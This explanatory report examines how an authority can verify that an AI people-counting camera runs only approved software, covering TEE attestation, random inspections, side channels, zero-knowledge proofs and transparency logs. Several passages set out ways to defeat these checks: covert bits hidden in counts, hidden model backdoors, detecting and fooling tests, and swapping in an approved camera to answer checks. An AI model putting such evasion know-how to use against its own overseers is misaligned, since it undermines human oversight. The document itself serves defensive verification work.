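A backdoor of this kind changes a model's output, but doesn't by itself turn a counting model into a face recogniser. It needs precise changes to the input, which would be hard to make by altering the scene in front of the camera. The main lesson for an authority is that a model can pass every practical test and still have a hidden function.

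### What a count can carry

A hidden function is useful to the company only if its result leaves the camera. Suppose the camera sends one 8-bit number a minute. A face template, the list of 512 numbers that describes a face, is 16,384 bits at 32 bits per number, so sending it would take 2,048 minutes. Naming one person on a watchlist of 1,000 needs only about 10 bits, because 2^10 is 1,024, and would take two minutes.

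| Hidden content | Size in bits | Time at 8 bits a minute |
|---|---|---|
| One name from a watchlist of 1,000 | 10 | 2 minutes (two messages) |
| Face template, 512 numbers of 8 bits | 4,096 | 8.5 hours |
| Face template, 512 numbers of 32 bits | 16,384 | 34 hours |
| Greyscale picture, 640 by 480 pixels | 2,457,600 | 213 days |

An inspector might notice if the camera reported 214 people on an empty platform. A more careful design would hide one bit in each message by making the count odd or even. No count would be off by more than one, so the errors would look like ordinary miscounts. Sending a name would take ten minutes, so the camera could still send 144 a day.

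The watchlist would have to be inside the camera. At one byte per number, 1,000 templates take up 512 kilobytes and could fit into an 8-megabyte model. But the approved hash covers the whole model, so the company couldn't add a new fare dodger without changing the hash. It might get around this by showing the person's photograph to the camera, if the software kept information from one picture to the next. VECODI would help prevent this because it erases temporary data after each run.

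The camera could also work without a watchlist, by sending a short code calculated from each face. Two messages carry 16 bits, enough for 65,536 codes. Cameras at two stations might report the same code for the same passenger, although differences in angle and light would often change the code.

A narrow output therefore keeps pictures inside the camera and makes it slow to extract face templates. It would largely prevent searches of old footage like those in the BriefCam case. But it doesn't stop a camera from reporting that a particular person on a built-in list has just walked past.

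An authority can narrow the output further, for example to one 8-bit total an hour. That carries 192 bits a day, enough for 19 names, and a name would arrive an hour or more after the person had passed. Measured software outside the network could also round the totals or change them slightly at random. The limit has to cover everything the company can observe. A single 32-bit confidence score sent with each count could carry three names, and small variations in message timing could carry more.

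### Testing a model before approval

An authority can measure the counter's accuracy on pictures from real stations. It can then photograph the same scene several times with different people standing in the same places. If the count is consistently odd for one person and even for another, the model is responding to identity. The authority can also train a small classifier on the network's internal numbers to test whether they identify people. Finally, it can check the package for unused models and outputs.

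These tests work best for abilities that are always active. If a trigger appears by chance in one picture in a million, a test with 10,000 random pictures has a 99 per cent chance of missing it, and a builder can choose a trigger that never appears by chance. An authority that wants more certainty can train the counter itself, with its own data and random numbers. It can also favour small networks, which have less spare capacity for a second task.

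### Tying a test result to a file

A test result is useful only for the file that was tested. If the manufacturer hands over the model, the authority can test it, hash it, and publish the test result and the hash, all without special hardware. If the manufacturer wants to keep the weights secret, it can run the test itself and use a TEE to prove the result, a method researchers call "property attestation".

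Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, built such a system with Intel's SGX. A script inside the protected area reads the model and the test pictures, hashes both and calculates the score. The hardware then signs a statement with three main parts:

signed result = signature(hash of model, hash of test set, accuracy)

The report also identifies the script, so the manufacturer can't replace it undetected with one that always reports a good score. A verifier checks that the test set and the script are the approved ones. If the station camera later reports the same model hash, the test result applies to the model it loaded.

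Chantasantitam and colleagues extended the idea to large models that run partly on a graphics processor. They used Intel's TDX and an Nvidia H100, so the system is for test laboratories and data centres, not cameras. Their report also covers the tokenizer and the state of the graphics processor.

Some test sets are too large to fit in protected memory, and the operator could change them on the disk after the system has hashed them. The system therefore hashes each item as it reads it, multiplies the hashes together and keeps the remainder after dividing by a 2,048-bit prime number. If the divisor were 101, for example, three items with the hashes 3, 5 and 7 would give a product of 105 and a remainder of 4, whatever order they came in. The system also includes each item's position in its hash, so that nobody can swap two items unnoticed.

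| System | Task | Time without attestation | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duddu and colleagues | Testing a 37-megabyte classifier on 11,853 face pictures | 11.4 minutes | 1.2 seconds |
| Duddu and colleagues | One answer from the same classifier | 229 milliseconds | 91 milliseconds |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Testing Llama-3.1-8B, test set in memory | 7.7 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Testing Llama-3.1-8B, test set on disk | 7.8 minutes | 59 seconds |

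The times without attestation already include any slowdown from running inside a TEE. *Machine Learning Property Attestations using TEEs* (2024), a poster on an early version, reported about 36 seconds to start the environment and 6 milliseconds to sign an accuracy result. An approval test happens once per model version, so none of these delays would matter much to an authority.

Proving each answer adds relatively more time. In tests by Duddu and colleagues, it increased the running time by between 39 and 3,955 per cent, with the highest figure for a tiny model that needed less than a millisecond. They suggest attesting a signing key once and then signing each answer with it, which cut the extra time for that model from 29.7 to 0.9 milliseconds.

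Camera makers often store a network's weights in fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 32, so that the network runs faster on an accelerator. The converted file has a different hash, and a test of the original does not cover it. The system by Chantasantitam and colleagues can sign a statement that the converted file was made from the original by a named method. This added about 5 per cent to the conversion time for Llama-3.1-8B. The statement doesn't show that the two versions behave alike, so the authority should test the converted file.

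Signed statements can also cover training. Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* shows how matching hashes link a training set to a model, the model to its converted version, and the converted version to a test score. To guard against the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, the statements would also have to show where the random numbers used in training came from.

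Attestation does not improve a poor test. Duddu and colleagues note that it guarantees that a computation took place, not that it was the right one. A manufacturer that knows the test pictures in advance can train its model to do well on them, so the authority should release the pictures only after the manufacturer has registered the model's hash.

The manufacturer may also own the computer that runs the test. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks, but a manufacturer that extracted the attestation key with a method like WireTap or TEE.fail could sign any score. An authority can avoid this by running the test on a machine in its own laboratory, where the TEE would still protect the manufacturer's weights from the laboratory's ordinary software.

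## Checks that do not depend on the device's own keys

Most of the evidence described so far depends on a signature made with a key inside a chip. If the railway company has extracted that key, or the manufacturer certifies whatever its customers ask for, a verifier can't tell a true report from a false one. The verifier can still use older methods, such as opening the camera, testing it with known scenes or measuring its power consumption. A newer method, the zero-knowledge proof, lets the verifier check the computation mathematically instead of trusting the processor.

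### Opening cameras at random

Buterin's proposal for digital guard dogs would let anyone pick a camera in a public place and take it apart to check it. Where the law allows this, an inspector can look for added circuit boards, a tapped sensor cable or a second lens, and compare the contents of the flash chip with the approved files.

Nobody can open every camera, but a random sample reveals a lot. If operators have altered a share *f* of all cameras and an inspector opens *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one altered camera is

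1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 2 per cent of cameras are altered, each has a 0.98 chance of being clean, and the chance that 149 are all clean is 0.98^149, or about 0.05. So 149 inspections give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered camera.

| Share of cameras altered | Inspections needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 29 |
| 5 per cent | 59 |
| 2 per cent | 149 |
| 1 per cent | 299 |
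| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 |

The total number of cameras does not appear in the formula, so 149 inspections are enough for ten thousand cameras or a million. A small fleet needs slightly fewer. If the railway company owns 500 cameras and has altered ten, 129 inspections give the same 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. But if it has altered only one, the inspector must open 475. Random inspection is therefore much more likely to catch a company that alters cameras across its whole network to follow fare dodgers than one that alters a single camera to watch a door.

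The formula also assumes that an inspector who opens an altered camera will notice the alteration. If the inspector notices only half the time, the 2 per cent in the example is effectively 1 per cent, and the inspector needs to open 299 cameras. If the company always restores the approved software before the inspector can examine it, no number is enough. Restoring it may take only a few seconds, and a switch in the housing could trigger it when someone removes the cover. The inspector could cut the power first, which preserves the flash memory but erases the working memory, where cameras like the Wyze V3 keep their model. If the company loads face recognition over the network each morning and never saves it to flash, cutting the power would erase the only copy on the camera.

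Hardware changes are much harder to undo at short notice. A physical inspection has a good chance of finding a voltage-fault implant, or an approved camera in a cupboard pointed at a screen. Neither would necessarily show up in a signed report.

An inspector can also make sure that nothing unapproved stays in memory, using a method Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed in 2010. The inspector sends the device enough random data to fill its entire memory, and the device has to prove that it still holds all of it. Random data cannot be compressed, so this leaves no room for a hidden program. Filling 640 megabytes, the total memory of an example camera, would take about 51 seconds over a 100-megabit connection. The inspector then installs the approved software. The method needs no secret key, but the inspector has to disconnect the camera from everything else and know how much memory it really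 has.

### Seals and images of the chip

A tamper-evident seal shows whether someone has opened the housing since the last visit. One inexpensive seal is clear lacquer mixed with glitter and brushed over the screws. The glitter settles in a random pattern that is very hard to reproduce, so the inspector can compare it with an earlier photograph. Seals are often weaker than they look. Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory reported in 2001 that it could defeat all 94 types it had studied, using quick, cheap and simple methods. Even a perfect seal would not reveal software that the company installed over the network.

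If the verifier distrusts the chip itself, it can compare the chip's circuits with the design. Endres Puschner and colleagues in Bochum tested this on four chips with structures of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. They compared electron-microscope images of the chips with design files that contained 40 deliberate differences. They found 37, and the three they missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip. Camera processors with even finer structures, such as the 8-nanometre Rockchip RK3588, would be harder to check. The method also requires the chip designer to hand over the design, and it destroys the chip.

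The hardware engineer Andrew Huang has proposed a gentler method. Silicon is transparent to some infrared light, so a modified camera can photograph a chip through its back while the chip is still on the circuit board, if the packaging leaves the back exposed. The pictures are too coarse to show individual transistors in a modern chip, but they put an upper bound on the size of a hidden circuit. Neither method shows which software a chip has loaded.

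### Measuring devices that neither side trusts

Arms-control specialists have spent decades on a similar problem. To confirm that a container holds a nuclear warhead, an inspector can measure its radiation, but the full measurement would reveal design secrets. An information barrier is a detector in a closed box that compares the measurement with an agreed standard and shows only a green or a red light. Like the people counter, it takes in a lot of detail and releases very little.

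The host worries that the box might store the measurement, and the inspector worries that it might always show green. Anyone left alone with the box before the measurement could alter it. The two sides can design it together from simple parts, build several copies and choose at random which to use and which to take apart.

Suppose the host supplies ten boxes, and the inspector picks one to use and four to open. If the host has altered two, the inspector uses an altered box and opens no altered one with a probability of

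2/10 × 5/9 ≈ 11 per cent

The inspector finds at least one altered box two times out of three. Altering more boxes, or only one, would give the host a smaller chance of success.

In the best-known trials, Britain worked with Norway. Hoibraten (2011) calls this the first collaboration between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state on verifying the dismantlement of warheads. The UK government's *UK arms control verification programme* describes two exercises based on an agreement between two invented countries, one with nuclear weapons and one without. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) reported on the first, a monitoring visit in Norway in June 2009. Norway played the nuclear state, and a radioactive cobalt source stood in for the warhead's plutonium. Work on a shared information barrier continued until at least 2015, according to the UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom Norway Initiative further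 research* (2015), which also describes six exercises for students from Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The trials showed that good equipment is not enough. *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that participants' confidence in the process was easily disrupted in a separate exercise by the United States and Britain in 2010 and 2011. Researchers at King's College London, working with British and Norwegian partners, concluded in *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* that protecting secrets probably makes complete confidence "impossible or at best very challenging". Inspectors also face the initialisation problem. Even if they follow a container from the first seal to the last, they still need to establish that the object inside was a real warhead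 to begin with. At the station, they would likewise need to establish that the camera on their bench is the one that filmed the platform.

An information barrier for cameras could be a box that reads the flash chip, hashes the contents and shows only whether they match the approved files. The inspector would see neither the manufacturer's secret weights nor any pictures left in memory. This is easier than measuring a warhead, because comparing hashes doesn't involve the variation found in radiation measurements.

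Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that countries could verify rules for AI in data centres after a few years of serious effort. They are much more pessimistic about mobile devices with sensitive uses, especially weapons, partly because no military wants to show its equipment to a rival. The political obstacles are smaller for a station camera, which stays in one place and usually involves no state secrets, but the railway company still has unsupervised access to the camera between inspections.

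### Testing with known scenes

A verifier can also check the camera's answers without opening the camera. To recognise the approved model, the verifier needs scenes that different models get wrong in different ways, such as a mannequin, a reflection or a person half hidden behind a pillar. An easy scene doesn't distinguish between models, because any decent counting model will report 14 people if 14 volunteers stand on the platform.

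If a substitute gives the same answer as the approved model in 90 per cent of such scenes, its chance of matching the approved model in 44 scenes in a row is 0.9^44, or about 1 per cent. If the two agree in 99 per cent, the verifier needs 459 scenes to reduce the chance to about 1 per cent. In practice it would need more, since small changes in the light can change the approved model's answers too.

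Choosing test inputs carefully reduces the number of tests needed. Xiaoyu Cao, Jinyuan Jia and Neil Gong developed IPGuard, which uses pictures close to the boundary between two answers, where separately trained networks often disagree. Language models can give a different answer each time, so Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin compared the distribution of many answers. In 2024 they used ordinary access to test 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and found that the answers from 11 of them were distributed differently from those produced by the weights Meta had published.

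These services had little reason to expect a test. A dishonest operator can prepare for one, as Volkswagen did. Software in its diesel cars detected an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls up. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The fraud came to light after researchers measured the exhaust during normal driving. A camera could detect a printed test card or an inspector's uniform in the same way. A safer test would have volunteers count passengers on an ordinary day and later compare their totals with the camera's.

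None of these tests, announced or not, would catch a company that leaves the people counter running and adds face recognition as a second model.

### Measuring power, emissions and time

The second model still needs electricity and time, which an inspector can measure. The current through a processor changes with each operation and creates a weak electromagnetic field that a probe can record. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) reports that researchers used such recordings to identify the types of layer in a neural network running on an accelerator on a reconfigurable chip. Convolutions, the main operation in most image networks, produced a repeating pattern with characteristic peaks, and a common activation function produced sharp spikes. The researchers could also count the layers in simple models, although this is harder when the hardware performs many operations at once.

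A verifier could check a model's design by measuring the device's power consumption or electromagnetic emissions. In 2020, Yun Xiang and colleagues used the power consumption of embedded devices to infer which network was running, with 96.5 per cent accuracy on average. In 2024, Ashley Kurian and colleagues at North Carolina State University used electromagnetic emissions to recover the layer settings of networks on Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator for small devices, with 99.91 per cent accuracy. Both teams wanted to show how a thief could copy a model's design.

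Expecting such accuracy at the station would be risky. A people counter and a face-recognition network can have the same layers and differ only in their weights, so their power use would look very similar. The probe also has to be close to the chip. *TimeTravel* (2024) describes an experiment that used a tenth of a second of emissions to identify types of electronic device, rather than AI models. Accuracy was above 92 per cent with the probe 1 to 4 centimetres from the chip and below 40 per cent at 7 centimetres. An inspector would therefore probably have to open the housing or fit a permanent probe when the camera is installed.

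Emissions also carry information about the data a model is processing. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026), researchers trained a classifier to tell which of 50 words a language model was processing, and a few hundred recordings per word gave usable results. Measurements of a camera might reveal something about the people in the picture, so the inspector's equipment would need its own information barrier. Manufacturers may also try to hide emissions to protect their models from theft, which would make a verifier's work harder. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) proposes such protection for the Edge TPU.

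Measuring how much of the time a camera spends analysing images may be more practical than identifying the model it runs. In the system that Schappacher-Tilp and colleagues built, analysing a frame took 65 milliseconds with the accelerator and about 2,000 milliseconds without it. At that speed, analysing one frame a minute would keep the accelerator busy about 0.1 per cent of the time, while continuous face recognition at 15 frames a second would keep it busy almost constantly. Many cameras receive power through their network cable, so an inspector could meter the power there and check for a single short rise each minute.

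The company could hide the extra work by making the camera draw the same power all day, or by smoothing its consumption with a battery. To guard against the first trick, the authority could record the camera's normal power profile when approving it. This would work best for a counter that is idle most of the time. If the approved model runs on every frame, a constant draw differs less from the normal profile.

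An inspector can also use timing to check memory without relying on a secret key. In 2004 Arvind Seshadri and colleagues presented SWATT, in which the verifier sends a random number and the device computes a checksum over its memory in an order that depends on that number. To return the right checksum, an altered program has to redirect some of these reads to a saved copy of the original, which takes extra time. The verifier must know the processor's exact speed and make sure no faster computer is helping. This is feasible with the camera on a bench, but much harder over the company's network.

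Network traffic is easier to measure. A signed count fits into about a kilobyte, so a camera that reports once a minute should send around 1.4 megabytes a day, compared with 43 gigabytes for continuous video. Encryption hides the contents of the traffic but not its volume. The verifier could install its own gateway that forwards one fixed-length message each minute and blocks everything else. This would stop video from leaving through the cable, but not through a hidden radio or a memory card that someone collects. The counts could still carry a few hidden bits.

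### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check that a statement is true without seeing the secret data behind it. For the station camera, the statement might be that the approved model, applied to a certain secret picture, outputs a count of 14 passengers. If the verifier could see the picture, it could run the model itself and would not need the proof.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes three building blocks that most of these proofs share. A commitment, which resembles a hash, fixes the weights and intermediate results so that the prover cannot change them later. The sumcheck protocol checks the large sums in matrix multiplications and convolutions. A lookup argument checks other operations by showing that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

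Sumcheck replaces a long addition with a few random questions. Suppose the prover claims that the numbers 1, 3, 4 and 10 add up to 18. All four are values of one formula,

h(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3y + 4xy

with x and y each set to 0 or 1. The check has three steps:

1. The prover adds the formula's values for y = 0 and y = 1, leaves x open and sends the result, 5 + 8x. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 5 and 13, add up to 18. It then picks a random x, say 10, which gives 85.
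2. The prover sends the formula for x = 10, which is 21 + 43y. The values at y = 0 and y = 1 are 21 and 64, which add up to 85. The verifier picks a random y, say 7, which gives 322.
3. The verifier needs only one value of the original formula, h(10, 7), which is also 322.

A prover who claims that the total is 19 must send a false expression in the first step, such as 5 + 9x. It agrees with the true one only at x = 0, so checking at a random x almost always reveals the false claim. Real systems calculate with remainders modulo a very large prime, which makes the chance of escaping detection negligible. A sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds. At the end, the prover opens its commitments to show that the last value is right. In practice, the prover usually derives the random values from a hash of its own messages, so it can produce a single file that anyone can check later.

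Even if the railway company controlled every chip and program that produces the proof, it could not prove a false count. The verifier relies on the mathematics, on error-free software and, for some proof systems, on a one-time set-up. Anyone who keeps the secret numbers from that set-up can forge proofs, so the company must not run the set-up itself.

The verifier also has to know exactly what a system proves. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examines zkCNN, a 2021 system for image networks. zkCNN's security definition rules out a false answer for a given picture and committed model. The system can also produce proofs of a model's overall accuracy, but its designers gave no security definition for them, so it is not fully clear what those proofs guarantee. An authority should not accept such a proof in place of its own approval test.

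### Proving times and frame rates

Proofs take far longer to produce than the calculations they cover. Xia and colleagues explain that neural networks run on 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, while proofs use numbers of 31 to about 256 bits and must account for every intermediate result. A camera's neural accelerator would therefore do little to speed up the proof.

Newer systems are much faster for image networks. Qu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *VerfCNN, Optimal Complexity zkSNARK for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a way to prove convolutions with less computation. Proving takes about ten times as long as running the network on an ordinary processor, compared with more than a thousand times for general-purpose methods. Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *zkComposer*, divide the network into groups of layers, prove them in parallel and link the proofs with shared commitments. *Bionetta*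 (2025) describes a system for proving on the user's own device, and *ZKTorch* (2025) describes one that accepts many types of network. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) applies an existing tool to a detector of faked videos. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) gives figures for zkCNN and for zkPyTorch, a more recent system.

| Source | Network | Time to prove one picture |
|---|---|---|
| *Toward Web 4.0*, on zkCNN | VGG-16 | 88.3 seconds |
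| Sanjaya and colleagues | VGG-16 | 20.6 seconds on 192 processor cores |
| Qu and colleagues | VGG-16 | 12.6 seconds |
| *Toward Web 4.0*, on zkPyTorch | VGG-16 | 2.2 seconds |
| *Bionetta* | MobileNetV2 | 24.5 seconds with 1.8 GB of memory |
| *Towards Trustworthy AI* | Detector of faked videos, 224 × 224 pixels | About 15 seconds on a computing cluster |
| *ZKTorch* | ResNet-50 | 6,270 seconds |

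The times come from different machines, so they are only roughly comparable. The company blog post *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, from noze, notes that the 2.2-second result is for CIFAR-10 images, which measure 32 by 32 pixels. A 640-by-480-pixel frame has 300 times as many pixels, so if the proving time grew in proportion, one frame would take 11 minutes.

Schappacher-Tilp and colleagues' system analyses 15.2 frames a second, so about 33 new frames would arrive during even a 2.2-second proof. The systems in the table are therefore too slow to prove every frame. One proof a minute is more realistic, because five of the seven times are under 60 seconds, although some of those required far more computing power than a camera has. Checking a proof is much faster, and took the verifier less than 3 milliseconds in Sanjaya and colleagues' tests. Their proofs for VGG-16 were about a megabyte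 each at the fastest setting, so one a minute would add up to 1.5 gigabytes a day.

The company could produce the proofs on a powerful server, but the server would need the pictures. A zero-knowledge proof hides the pictures from the verifier but not from whoever makes the proof, so the company could also run face recognition on them. The pictures would stay inside the camera only if the camera produced the proof itself.

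Proofs for larger models may become practical sooner than these figures suggest. Xia and colleagues list a claim by the company Attestable that it can prove the output of the 31-billion-parameter language model Gemma 4 at 53 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100. The claim comes from Attestable's own blog, and noze notes that the company did not disclose the total proving time, the memory required or the proof system. *Beyond Training* (2026) still rates such proofs as needing research and development, and none of the four AI vendors it examined offers them.

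Checking only a random sample of the calculation takes less computation than proving all of it. The prover commits to all of the model's internal numbers, and the verifier asks to see a few. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that this works because two models with clearly different answers must also differ in their internal numbers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that, for the language model Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and a full proof took 388.3 seconds. The sample was larger, at 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes for the full proof.

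This is good evidence that the whole model has not been replaced, but a prover who falsifies only a few numbers may escape detection. The sample would also give the verifier some of the network's internal numbers, which may contain information about the picture.

### Why the picture still needs a trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof can show that the approved model counted 14 people in some picture, but, as with VECODI, the company could supply any picture. To prevent this, a chip at the sensor would have to sign a hash of each picture the camera takes, and the proof would have to show that the count came from the picture with that hash.

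*ZK-IMG* (2022) describes an early system of this kind for edited photographs. It starts from a picture signed by the camera and proves that only permitted changes, such as cropping, were made to produce the published version. A single change took at least 7.5 seconds to prove on a large rented server, and calculating the hashes inside the proof required by far the most computation. A people counter would have to prove these hashes as well as the network's computation.

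The verifier would no longer have to trust the camera's processor, operating system or accelerator to calculate the count correctly, but it would still have to trust the key in the sensor, and therefore the sensor's maker. A verifier that does not trust the maker would have to open a random sample of cameras and examine their sensors.

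## Who approves, who verifies, and what people nearby can learn

Whether a verifier reads a camera's flash chip or checks its signed report, the last step is to compare the files found with the files somebody has approved. The railway company therefore doesn't need to attack a chip if it can get the hash of its face-recognition software onto the approved list. With attestation, people have to trust whoever lists the hashes, signs the updates and revokes the keys, instead of the company that runs the camera.

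### The life of an approval

Approval begins with a reviewer, who reads the source code of the counting program and its loader to find out what they can do, and tests the model. But the camera runs a compiled file, which may not match the code the reviewer read. In March 2024 the software engineer Andres Freund discovered a backdoor in xz, a compression library used throughout Linux. The script that activated it was in the packaged releases but not in the public code repository, so reading the repository alone would not have revealed the whole attack.

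A reproducible build closes this gap. Anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file, so the authority, an auditor and a university can each compile the program and compare hashes. Developers first have to remove details that vary between computers, such as dates and folder names. The comparison can't detect a corrupted compiler if everyone uses the same one.

Weights are harder to reproduce, because training splits long sums among many processors and the order of addition affects rounding. If every result is rounded to three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, but adding the two 0.4s together first gives 101. Training repeats such sums so often that two runs rarely produce identical files. An authority would therefore usually test and hash one weights file, and ask others to reproduce only its conversion for the accelerator.

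The authority then publishes the reference values in a signed list. Each entry should name the camera model, the chip revision, the software version and the settings it covers. The list needs an expiry date, since someone who controls a verifier's network connection could otherwise keep supplying an old copy.

Every update changes a hash, so the authority has to approve it again. If the authority needs thirty days to review the repair of a serious flaw, operators must either keep running the flawed version during that time or install the repaired one without approval. Measuring the model and the operating system separately shortens the wait, because the authority can approve a repaired operating system without testing the model again. It still has to review the repair, since a new operating system could send the images somewhere else.

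The manufacturer's own assurance is not enough at this stage. In 2020, intruders altered the build process of the US software company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers received signed updates containing a backdoor. Reference values from SolarWinds would have matched those updates, because the company would have hashed the altered file. An independent build from clean source would have produced a different hash.

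Revocation withdraws a hash after someone finds a flaw, or a key after it leaks, as Google did with the Android keyboxes. If the authority revokes a version at once, many honest operators fail the next check, but if it waits, the railway company can exploit the flaw. A short, published deadline is probably the best compromise. When the manufacturer stops repairing the software, the hashes still match but new flaws stay unfixed, so the approval should also lapse on a date that the operator knew when it bought the camera.

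### Public logs of approved software

Whoever holds the authority's signing key could still secretly sign a second version with face recognition for one station, and show everyone else the ordinary list. A transparency log is designed to expose this. It is a public record that its keeper can add to, but nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. Web browsers adopted such logs after intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch company, issued false certificates for Google and other websites in 2011. Website owners can now watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

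The log arranges the hashes of its entries in a tree, much as dm-verity does with blocks of storage, and its keeper signs the top hash. The keeper can prove that a log of a million entries contains a certain file by supplying about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries. The keeper could still show one log to a camera and another to the public. To prevent this, independent organisations called witnesses countersign each new top hash after checking that the log extends the version they last signed.

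Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, runs AI models on Apple's servers for requests too demanding for an iPhone, and it uses a public log to protect users from Apple itself. Apple records the hash of every production version of the server software in the log and releases the software for researchers to inspect. Before sending a request, the phone checks a server's attestation report against the log and encrypts the request only for servers that pass. An Apple employee who secretly installed a different version on one server would receive no readable requests unless that version appeared in the log. Users still have to trust Apple's chips and the certificates for those chips' keys.

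A passenger cannot withhold the light that reaches a camera's lens the way the phone can withhold its data from a suspicious server, so the check has to happen inside the camera. The measured loader would accept a model package only with the authority's signature, proof that the log contains the package, and signatures from several witnesses. A secret second version would then either appear in the public log or fail to load. If the company has defeated the boot ROM, however, it can remove this check along with all the others.

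Somebody also has to read the log. A passengers' association would need an alert whenever an entry applied to its station. An entry labelled "people counter, package 13" shows that a new file exists but not what it does. The authority could publish the file or, if the weights are secret, deposit it with an independent laboratory. The log could also list camera certificates, so that readers could notice if a station with 40 cameras had 41 certified keys.

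### When the state runs the cameras

In the BriefCam case, a ministry ran the software and a separate authority, the CNIL, could order the ministry to stop. This separation is weaker where a government operates the cameras, appoints the people who approve their software, and can order the manufacturer to sign whatever it wants.

Governments have tried to compel such signatures. In February 2016 a US court ordered Apple to help the FBI by writing a version of the iPhone's operating system that would allow unlimited guesses at one phone's passcode. The FBI needed Apple because the phone would run only software signed by Apple. Apple objected, and the government dropped the case in March after someone else unlocked the phone. That dispute was public, but Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets ministers, with a judge's approval, require companies to maintain certain technical capabilities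 and forbids the companies to reveal the order without permission.

One proposed response is to require several signatories. A camera might accept a package only if three of five organisations sign it, for example the ministry, the data protection authority, a university, a civil liberties group and a laboratory abroad. The ministry would then need two of the others to approve a version, and any three could block it by refusing. But a government can give orders to every signatory on its territory, and whoever can replace signatories controls the outcome in the long run. Signatories that can't afford a review may approve whatever the others did, and an urgent repair has to wait for three signatures.

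If a government forces the manufacturer to sign a model, domestic signatures can't expose it, but a log with witnesses in other countries can, because the camera will not load the model until it has become public. The government could respond by ordering a batch of cameras whose loaders skip the log.

Open hardware is meant to make such a batch easier to detect. OpenTitan, a project that Google and the non-profit company lowRISC announced with other partners in 2019, publishes the design of a root-of-trust chip, including its circuits and boot code. Researchers can search the design for hidden functions, and manufacturers in several countries can build it. Checking that the chip in a particular camera follows the published design still requires the imaging methods described above. OpenTitan also covers only the root of trust, so the sensor, the image processor and the neural accelerator would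 usually remain closed designs.

A government can also change the law and approve a face-recognition model openly. The log would then show when each version was approved, which would help courts and voters, but it would not keep the software off the cameras.

### Checking a camera with a phone

Passengers would have to rely on all these institutions unless they could query the camera themselves. Thomas Winkler and Bernhard Rinner, of the University of Klagenfurt in Austria, spent several years developing cameras that allow this.

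Winkler and Rinner began with a system for operators. Their 2009 paper, *Applications of Trusted Computing in Pervasive Smart Camera Networks*, describes a camera whose measurements cover the boot loader, Linux, the read-only file system, each image-processing program and the settings that connect those programs. The control room regularly requests a signed report, which includes the reading of a TPM clock that resets at every restart. Outsiders could not yet check anything. The prototype emulated a TPM in software and took 79 milliseconds to sign a report. Hardware TPMs from four makers took between 354 and 948 milliseconds.

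Winkler and Rinner, in *User-Based Attestation for Trustworthy Visual Sensor Networks*, then gave the check to passers-by. An improved version, with a real TPM in the camera and an app for Android phones, followed from Winkler and Rinner (2011), in *User Centric Privacy Awareness in Video Surveillance*. The user holds the phone with its screen towards the camera, and the check proceeds as follows:

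1. The phone displays a barcode containing a nonce and the phone's network address.
2. The camera reads the barcode. Its TPM signs the measurements together with the nonce, and the camera sends the report over Wi-Fi.
3. The phone forwards the report to a TrustCenter, which compares the measurements with those of software it has reviewed. It returns a signed description in plain language, for instance that the camera does not stream video.
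4. The phone displays a second barcode with a new nonce.
5. The camera photographs this barcode, and its TPM signs the photograph.
6. The phone checks that the photograph shows the new nonce and that both signatures come from the same TPM.

The first three steps establish only that some approved camera has answered. A compromised camera could have forwarded the request to an untouched one, as in the cuckoo attack. The second barcode identifies the camera that answered. Approved software signs only photographs from its own sensor, not pictures received over the network, so if the signed photograph shows the new nonce, the approved camera must have had the barcode in view.

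That reasoning holds against malicious software on a camera, the threat Winkler and Rinner mainly had in mind. The railway company could get round it by putting the approved camera in a cupboard in front of a screen, as described above, because that camera would sign a photograph of the barcode on the screen. Winkler and Rinner expected attacks on the visual channel to be easy to spot, but passengers can't see into the cupboard.

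They also acknowledge that a dishonest operator could fit two processing boards into one housing, one to respond to phones and one to do other work. They suggest having another party, perhaps a government agency, certify the cameras, and conclude that people ultimately have to trust someone.

With the real TPM, the whole check took about 3.2 seconds, including roughly 2.7 for the TPM. This excludes the TrustCenter, which the team had built only in rudimentary form and expected to take up to several seconds. If the phone displays the second barcode without waiting for the TrustCenter's answer, the check takes 3.0 seconds and the TrustCenter has 1.8 seconds to work in the background. Certifying the camera's signing key in advance would cut the total to 2.2 seconds but leave the TrustCenter only about one second.

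Distance is a bigger obstacle at the station. The camera reliably read barcodes on a 4-inch phone screen from up to 65 centimetres away, and on a tablet from up to 150 centimetres. Winkler and Rinner suggested a telescopic extender for the earlier version, which managed 40 centimetres. The short range does keep a neighbouring camera from reading the code by mistake.

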